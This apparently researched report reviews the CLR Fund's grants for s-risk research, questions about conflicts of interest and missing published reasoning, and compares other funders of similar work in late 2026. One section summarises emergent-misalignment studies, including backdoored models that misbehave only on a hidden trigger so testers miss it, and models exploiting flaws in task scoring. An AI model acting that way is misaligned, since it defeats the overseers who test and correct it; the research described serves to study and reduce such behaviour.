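In September 2019, the fund granted $39,200 to Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that studies how to improve the lives of wild animals and planned to look at the subject from a long-term perspective. The managers acknowledged that the grant fell outside the fund's main priorities. They thought the charity's expectations were too optimistic and its long-term arguments underdeveloped, and they did not evaluate it thoroughly. They made the grant partly because they hoped the research might increase concern for preventing suffering in general, and partly because the fund had plenty of money. By the end of 2024, the fund held far less and had less room for such grants.

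The managers had said they wanted to know more about whether such interventions can be reversed and how well they last. *Persistence and reversibility* (Eckerström Liedholm, 2019) addressed both points for the charity within four months of the payment. It defines persistence as how long an action's effects last compared with what would have happened without it. For example, if people plant a forest where one would have grown by itself 25 years later, they can take credit for only 25 years of forest.

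Reversibility is the share of an effect that is worth undoing if things go badly. Suppose people dam a river, regret it and remove the dam. Removing it drains 95% of the flooded land at once, but draining the rest would require heavy machinery and cost more than it is worth, so the dam was 95% reversible. In the report, this share is the *r* that maximises *r × V − C(r) × E*, where *V* is the value of a complete reversal, *C(r)* is the cost of reversing that share, and *E* is how much good each unit of money would do in its next best use.

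Ideally, people planning to help wild animals would choose changes that last without upkeep but that humans could still undo. Such changes seem to be rare, according to the report, though gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population, might be an example. These two criteria are useful for thinking about any intervention with uncertain effects, but their connection to s-risks from AI is remote, as the managers had expected.

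In 2019 the managers wrote that they might make no further grants in this area. Eleven months later they gave $47,409 to Animal Ethics, another charity, to encourage academics and animal advocates to work on wild animal suffering. The managers worried that careless activists might do harm, for example by calling for the destruction of rainforests, but thought Animal Ethics understood the danger. The fund has supported only one other charity, Rethink Priorities, which received $26,000 in 2018, mainly to survey effective altruists' views on population ethics. No charity has received a grant since August 2020.

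### The grants of 2025 and 2026

The three most recent grants are far smaller than most of these. In October 2025 Anders Cairns Woodruff received $1,300 to study what causes emergent misalignment and how to reduce it. Emergent misalignment is the effect in which a model trained to write insecure code also behaves badly on unrelated questions.

Jan Betley and colleagues investigated the cause by changing the training data so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Models trained on this data did not become misaligned, so the apparent purpose of writing the code seems to matter. The researchers also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared. These models misbehaved only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know about it would miss the problem.

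A later case study published by the Center on Long-Term Risk found the effect after training a model on data that was not obviously harmful. GPT-4.1, trained on statements expressing unpopular tastes in music, architecture and similar subjects, gave misaligned answers to the original test questions 15.9% of the time.

Woodruff co-authored a 2025 paper, led by CLR, that proposes inoculation prompting and reports that it reduces emergent misalignment, which fits the purpose of the grant. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic then found that the method also works against misalignment that arises when models learn to exploit flaws in how their tasks are scored. CLR does not say whether the $1,300 paid for work on the paper. Since the paper and the payment date from the same year, the research may have been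 largely finished before the money arrived.

In February 2026 Matt Hampton received $5,000 to model the conditions required for specific harmful scenarios. Tim Parker received £1,200 in March for research on acausal interactions between advanced AI agents. CLR's grant list does not link either grant to a publication, but both were made less than a year ago. Grants this small can pay for a short project or some expenses, but not for a year of full-time research like Stiennon's and Cirstea's.

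### Grants that preceded a post at CLR

Hampton has since joined CLR as a Research Affiliate, a paid position in a programme that CLR launched in June 2026, according to its *Research Affiliates Program* (2026) page. Two earlier recipients, Niels Warncke (£3,200 in May 2024) and Dylan Xu ($3,000 in July 2024), had a more direct connection to CLR. CLR describes each grant as a "Collaborative project with CLR staff before joining as a Fellow". Warncke now leads CLR's empirical research.

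It is unclear how these grants fit the rule against funding CLR and its affiliated projects. CLR does not define "affiliated project", and the rule can be read in two ways.

On a narrow reading, the rule is about who receives the money. Warncke, Xu and Hampton were individuals, the fund's usual recipients, and none had yet taken up the post in question. Hampton's grant also came four months before the affiliates programme began. In a field with so few researchers, some people will receive a grant and later work at one of the field's main organisations, as Anthony DiGiovanni did.

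On a broader reading, the rule is about who benefits. A project that CLR's staff help carry out is at least partly CLR's own, and CLR also gets to work with a future fellow before the fellowship starts. Donors gave this money for grants to outside people and projects, and CLR could have paid for the same work from its own budget. The decision-makers were not independent of CLR either, since two of the three fund managers sit on its board.

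The narrow reading fits the wording of the rule better, and there is no sign that money from these grants went to CLR. But the stated reason for the rule is a conflict of interest, which was present in the grants to Warncke and Xu regardless of who received the money. Hampton's case is much weaker, because the only evidence of a connection is that the post came after the grant. The sums are small, and CLR discloses the collaboration in its descriptions. CLR could settle most of the question by defining "affiliated projects" and explaining why it paid for this work from the fund.

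### The end of published reasons

CLR has published no such explanation for any of the 26 grants first paid since June 2022, which make up more than half of the list. The grants total $230,043, £190,655 and €2,500. They include Chan's $85,144 scholarship, one of the largest awards the fund has made to an individual.

When the Effective Altruism Foundation launched the fund in 2018, it promised to experiment with ways of publishing its reasoning and evaluating past grants, perhaps by making predictions and checking them. It added that this would probably depend on the number and size of grants. The managers explained the 20 grants that began before 2022. Writing several paragraphs about a £2,000 grant may not be worth the time, but that does not explain why the managers gave no reasons for funding Chan's degree or for giving Cirstea £43,000.

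No public evaluation of the fund's grants appears to exist beyond a few remarks in CLR's annual reviews. *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* lists publications by three recipients, including two articles by Arif Ahmed in the philosophy journal *Mind*. In the same review, CLR wrote that it had found open calls for applications "not to be very valuable so far". It did not explain why, though the fund's managers had doubts about the grants to the Modeling Cooperation team, Sevilla and Wild Animal Initiative, all of which came from the 2019 round.

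A year later the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote that, as far as it could already tell, the grants "seem to have resulted in some meaningful publications and activities". In the same review it said that it did not systematically evaluate even its own research, which it called "not ideal". It had intended to start such evaluations in 2021 but lacked the staff time. Its 2022 and 2025 reviews mention the fund but do not assess its grants.

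Donors will not find an assessment elsewhere either. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities, includes the fund among the programmes it supports. But its *Center on Long-Term Risk Fund* page gives no information on cost-effectiveness beyond the importance of the problem and a "reasonably promising approach". Giving What We Can relies on other evaluators and does not assess individual charities itself.

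Readers can compare the managers' expectations for the older grants with what happened, and see, for example, that the managers were right to be unsure about Stiennon's methods. CLR has published no such expectations for the later grants. Applicants who want to know what persuades the managers have to rely on explanations from 2021 or earlier. Most of these concern grants that Brian Tomasik, Jonas Vollmer and Lukas Gloor approved, and none of the three still decides on grants.

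## How the fund compares with other sources of money for the same work

When the fund opened in 2018, donors could already give to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which had made grants for work on catastrophic risks since 2017. The Effective Altruism Foundation therefore had to explain why donors should support a second fund. The LTFF has since closed, and much larger funders now fund some of the same work.

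### The case for a separate fund

The Effective Altruism Foundation recommended its fund to donors who wanted to improve the long-term future, above all by reducing s-risks from AI. Such donors might put special moral weight on suffering, expect the future to go badly, or believe that too few people worked on the problem. They also needed to trust the fund managers. The foundation thought academic research on s-risks was too new for any senior scholar to judge proposals by expected impact, so donors had few other experts to rely on.

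Jonas Vollmer, one of the fund's managers, acknowledged at the time that its first priorities overlapped with general AI safety. He suggested that research on decision theory, for example, might raise the chance of the best possible futures by making mutually beneficial trade more likely. Vollmer also advised the LTFF and hoped to coordinate the two funds.

The overlap with general AI safety weakens the argument from neglect, because other funders have their own reasons to pay for work that also reduces other risks. It weakens the argument from values less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people lose control of advanced AI, and that one in a hundred such cases leads to suffering on an astronomical scale. The chance of that outcome is then 0.1%. A project that makes failures milder might halve it to 0.05% and leave the 10% unchanged. A funder who counts only losses of control would see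 no benefit in that project, even though it would halve the s-risk.

### The Long-Term Future Fund and its successors

The LTFF closed in August 2026. It had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, the group of funds at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) that included it. The total is about 22 times what the CLR Fund has paid out.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives one manager's reasons for closing the fund. Many other grantmakers had entered AI safety since 2017, and the managers had other work that seemed more valuable. Some of the grants this manager most wanted to make, including grants to individuals, also created legal or reputational risks for CEA.

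The same manager doubted that full-time grantmakers develop deep enough views of a field to back promising ideas that others overlook. The LTFF had relied mainly on people who spent most of their time on the kind of work they funded. This is an argument for specialist managers, and Tobias Baumann and Emery Cooper still fill that role at the CLR Fund.

EA Funds has taken the opposite approach with the LTFF's replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, which has full-time staff. The new fund started with about $1 million from the LTFF and concentrates on technical AI safety and AI governance. It will also consider work on digital sentience, but expects this to be a small minority of grants. The launch announcement does not mention s-risks. Applicants could reasonably present conflict between AI systems as a catastrophic risk, but a proposal about the suffering of digital minds would probably have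 to compete for the small share of grants outside the fund's main areas.

The LTFF's managers are distributing most of the other $2.8 million or so through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that recommends grants to a group of donors. Evaluators rank the projects, and each donor decides which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give each one. If several donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For example, two donors giving away $6 million and $2 million would pay $30,000 and $10,000 towards a $40,000 project.

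No evaluator can veto a recommendation, so a proposal on s-risks may need only one sympathetic evaluator and a donor who follows that evaluator's advice. The CLR Fund, by contrast, requires two votes out of three.

Conflicts of interest arise here too. Oliver Habryka, who founded Lightcone Commons, was also an LTFF manager. The platform waived its fees on the LTFF's money, but a commenter on the announcement pointed out that the larger problem is bias in choosing recipients, since many will be friends or former colleagues of the grantmakers.

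### CLR's Research Affiliates Program

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now also pays independent researchers by employing them as research affiliates on one-year contracts, renewable if both sides agree. Affiliates choose their own research, but it must aim to reduce s-risks. CLR is most interested in deliberate harm, for example from conflict between AI systems or malevolent people who control them. It particularly wants new research agendas outside its current focus and ways to automate conceptual research.

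By November 2026, five months after the launch, CLR had four affiliates and was looking for more. James Faville works on acausal interactions and AI conflict. John Massey studies macrostrategy and challenges existing interventions. Niki Dupuis connects CLR's theoretical work to concrete accounts of how AI might develop. The fourth, Matt Hampton, had received $5,000 from the fund in February.

An affiliate gets a salary adjusted for location and personal circumstances, work expenses, a research manager and, by default, a weekly meeting. In return, the affiliate writes a quarterly report and discusses it with CLR, which renews contracts based on the quality of the research. Affiliates can work part-time and can keep a position elsewhere. CLR prefers people in London or the San Francisco Bay Area and can sponsor most British visas. It expects applicants to have a research direction and examples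 of relevant work, and does not reply to everyone who expresses interest.

The program offers the kind of support the fund gave Nisan Stiennon in 2021, but with closer supervision. It cannot have caused the fall in grants after 2024, because it began in June 2026. Four salaries almost certainly cost CLR far more than the roughly $8,000 the fund has granted since the start of 2025. A researcher who needs a living income is now more likely to get it from CLR as an employee than as a grant recipient.

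### Three kinds of support from the Cooperative AI Foundation

The Cooperative AI Foundation is a charity that supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. It has run its own research grants and a doctoral fellowship, and in 2026 it joined several larger organisations in a call for proposals.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's own grants, described in *Research Grants 2025* (2025), were open to people without a university post, but all 12 awards on its list, last updated in December 2024, went to research at universities. They ranged from £10,000 for a project at University College London to $500,000 for laboratories at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Early-career researchers could apply for up to £100,000 on a separate track, which also considered how much the grant would help their careers. The 2025 round has closed, and the foundation does not appear to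 have opened another of its own.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's doctoral fellowship is open until 20 December 2026. For the 2026 fellowship, the foundation offered "top candidates" a living stipend of up to $40,000 a year (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025). *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports that it chose 14 fellows from 240 applications, about 6%. *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026) lists budgets for computing, conferences and wellbeing, but no stipend. Doctoral students who need one should check whether it is available before they apply.

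The Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a joint funding call, with support from Google.org. The foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offers up to $10 million to "independent or academic researchers and institutions". The rules in the foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* are stricter and allow only universities, charities and similar organisations to receive the money.

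Independent researchers could therefore apply, but they could not be paid directly. Before their award became final, they would have to join an eligible non-profit or find a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and manages a grant for someone else. The call closed in August 2026, with decisions due in the autumn, but the partners do not seem to have announced any awards by early December.

### Macroscopic Ventures and grantmaking.ai

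Macroscopic Ventures is a non-profit whose interests are unusually close to CLR's. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* page lists its aims as reducing existential risks from conflict, preventing malevolent or fanatical people from misusing AI, and improving AI welfare. Macroscopic gave about $30 million in grants in 2025, nearly twenty times what the CLR Fund has ever granted. Macroscopic's job advertisement *Operations Manager, Finance and Compliance* put its 2026 budget at up to $100 million, though this includes investments and work on animal welfare.

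Conflict and malevolent actors are also CLR's two main examples of deliberately caused s-risks, so the claim that other funders neglect them is much weaker than it was in 2018. Macroscopic has made grants to both CLR and the Cooperative AI Foundation, so its money may reach s-risk researchers who never apply to it.

It is unclear whether Macroscopic considers unsolicited proposals, but it did take part in Astralis Foundation's open call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026). The call offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. It closed in October and had little to do with s-risks.

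The website grantmaking.ai was a better prospect for people seeking small sums. It offered $5,000 to $50,000 per application from a total of $1 million (Brooks, 2026, *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*). Individuals could apply without a legal entity. Applications were public, though applicants could keep some sensitive details private, and grant recipients had to publish quarterly updates. The reviewers aimed to decide by 28 July 2026, and no second round seems to have followed. People can still post a project on the site for donors to find.

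The table compares these options in early December 2026.

| Source of money | Aim | Who can apply | Usual size | Form | Deadline | Unsolicited applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLR Fund | Reduce s-risks | Individuals, charities, academic institutions | $1,300 to $5,000 since 2025; much more before | Grant | None | Yes |
| CLR Research Affiliates Program | Reduce s-risks | Researchers able to work independently | Salary; amount not published | One-year job | None | Yes |
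| Cooperative AI Foundation: own grants | Cooperative AI | Individuals and institutions | £10,000 to £385,000; median about £150,000 | Grant | 2025 round closed | Only during rounds |
| Cooperative AI Foundation: doctoral fellowship | Cooperative AI | Current and future PhD students | Not stated for 2027; stipend of up to $40,000 a year in 2026 round | Fellowship | 20 December 2026 | Yes |
| Cooperative AI Foundation: joint call | Safety of large groups of AI agents | Researchers; only non-profit organisations receive money | Up to $300,000, or $300,000 to $1 million | Grant | Closed August 2026 | Not now |
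| LTFF | Long-term future, mainly AI risk | Closed | None | None | Closed August 2026 | No |
| Transformative AI Fund | Mainly catastrophic risks from AI | Individuals and organisations | $10,000 to $150,000 | Grant | None | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | Set by participating donors; much of it AI safety | Individuals, charities, companies | Varies; about $20 million in first round | Grants from several donors | Rolling; rounds planned every three months | Yes |
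| Macroscopic Ventures | AI conflict, misuse and welfare, among others | Unclear outside specific calls | Not published | Grants and investments | No current call known | Unclear |
| grantmaking.ai | Reduce existential risk from AI | Individuals and organisations | $5,000 to $50,000 | Grant | 2026 round over | Can post projects |

The figures for the Transformative AI Fund come from EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page, which adds that grants rarely exceed $300,000.

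### Where cooperative AI and s-risk research part

Research on bargaining, threats and commitments belongs to both fields. The Cooperative AI Foundation thinks the most important failures of cooperation happen when agents have different objectives, and it has invited work on preventing the most severe conflicts involving AI. Both the foundation and the CLR Fund have funded closely related research at Michael Wellman's laboratory. The foundation also gave Joseph Halpern of Cornell $123,682 to define intention, including the shared intention that cooperation requires. This is close to the problem Stiennon worked on.

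Cooperative AI and s-risk research have different goals, however. A cooperative AI researcher might build a tool that helps millions of people reach a collective decision, which could be very valuable without making astronomical suffering any less likely. An s-risk researcher might accept that some conflicts will happen and look for ways to make them less terrible, such as safe Pareto improvements.

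The joint call covered only part of cooperative AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes purely conceptual or philosophical work and simple game-theoretic models that researchers cannot credibly extend to realistic groups of AI agents. It also excludes the alignment of individual models, and training methods tested only on single agents or pairs.

These exclusions would rule out much of what the CLR Fund has supported. Stiennon's theorems and Arif Ahmed's philosophy would not have qualified. Neither would a study of safe Pareto improvements between two simple programs, though an experiment with many language-model agents making commitments in a realistic marketplace might qualify. CLR's work on model personas falls outside the call because it is about individual models, but it could appeal to general AI safety funders because emergent misalignment concerns them too.

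Proposals with little value to anyone else are the most likely to depend on a funder concerned with s-risks. Examples include research on acausal interactions, comparisons of s-risks with other moral priorities, designs that make AI failures cause less suffering without making them less likely, and work on suffering in a future where humanity flourishes. The organisers of grantmaking.ai define existential risk as extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, so a future with happy humans and vast numbers of miserable digital minds might not count.

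Two of the fund's three latest grants were for roughly this kind of research, one on acausal interactions and the other on the conditions for specific harmful scenarios. A separate fund is easiest to justify for such work, but the fund has recently supported very little of it.

### Three hypothetical applicants

The CLR Fund is the obvious place to start for a student who needs $5,000 for a project on safe Pareto improvements. The subject is one of CLR's two main agendas, the amount equals the fund's largest grant since the start of 2025, and there is no application deadline. The Cooperative AI Foundation's grants are unsuitable because no round is open and the £10,000 minimum is more than twice what the student needs. A doctoral student could also apply for the foundation's fellowship by 20 December, if its budgets would cover the project's costs.

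The Transformative AI Fund is a reasonable second choice, although its usual grants start at $10,000. If the student mainly needs paid time and supervision, they could apply for the Center on Long-Term Risk's eight-week summer fellowship in London. The center says applications for 2027 open in March.

If the student needed tuition instead, the CLR Fund would be a less promising option, since it last paid for a degree in December 2024. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, lists support on its *Apply for funding* page for graduate study and self-study by people who want careers in reducing global catastrophic risks. The student would need to explain how the degree serves that broader aim.

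**An independent researcher wants a year's salary.** If the research is specifically about s-risks, the Research Affiliates Program is probably the best option. The researcher would need a developed research plan and would have to work for CLR and accept quarterly reviews. Someone who wants to remain independent could apply to the CLR Fund, but could not count on a full year's income. A one-year grant the size of Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea's (£43,000) would have used about a third of the fund's balance at the end of 2024.

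A researcher whose work would also reduce other risks from AI should also apply to the Transformative AI Fund and Lightcone Commons. Both support individuals, and a year's salary would usually fit within the Transformative AI Fund's normal grant range. For work on acausal interactions, the affiliates program looks much more promising, particularly since CLR has already taken on Faville to study these interactions.

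**A university laboratory seeks $250,000 for work on bargaining between AI agents.** The CLR Fund made a grant of almost exactly this size to Wellman's laboratory in 2021, but the fund's last published balance would not cover another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's own grants would suit the project best, and the joint call's lower tier would also have covered it, but neither is open. The laboratory could ask the foundation about future rounds and meanwhile prepare a two-page pre-proposal, which the foundation required in 2025.

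Lightcone Commons is the most realistic of the open options because several donors can share the cost. The Transformative AI Fund could in principle pay the full amount, but this would use about a quarter of its starting money. Macroscopic has a large enough budget and a clear interest in conflict between AI systems, so a short enquiry would be worthwhile even without an open call.

The amount of overhead the laboratory can charge also depends on the funder. Schmidt Sciences limits it to 10% of the whole award, or $25,000 of a $250,000 budget. The CLR Fund and, for its own grants, the Cooperative AI Foundation limit it to 10% of direct costs, or $22,727 of the same budget.
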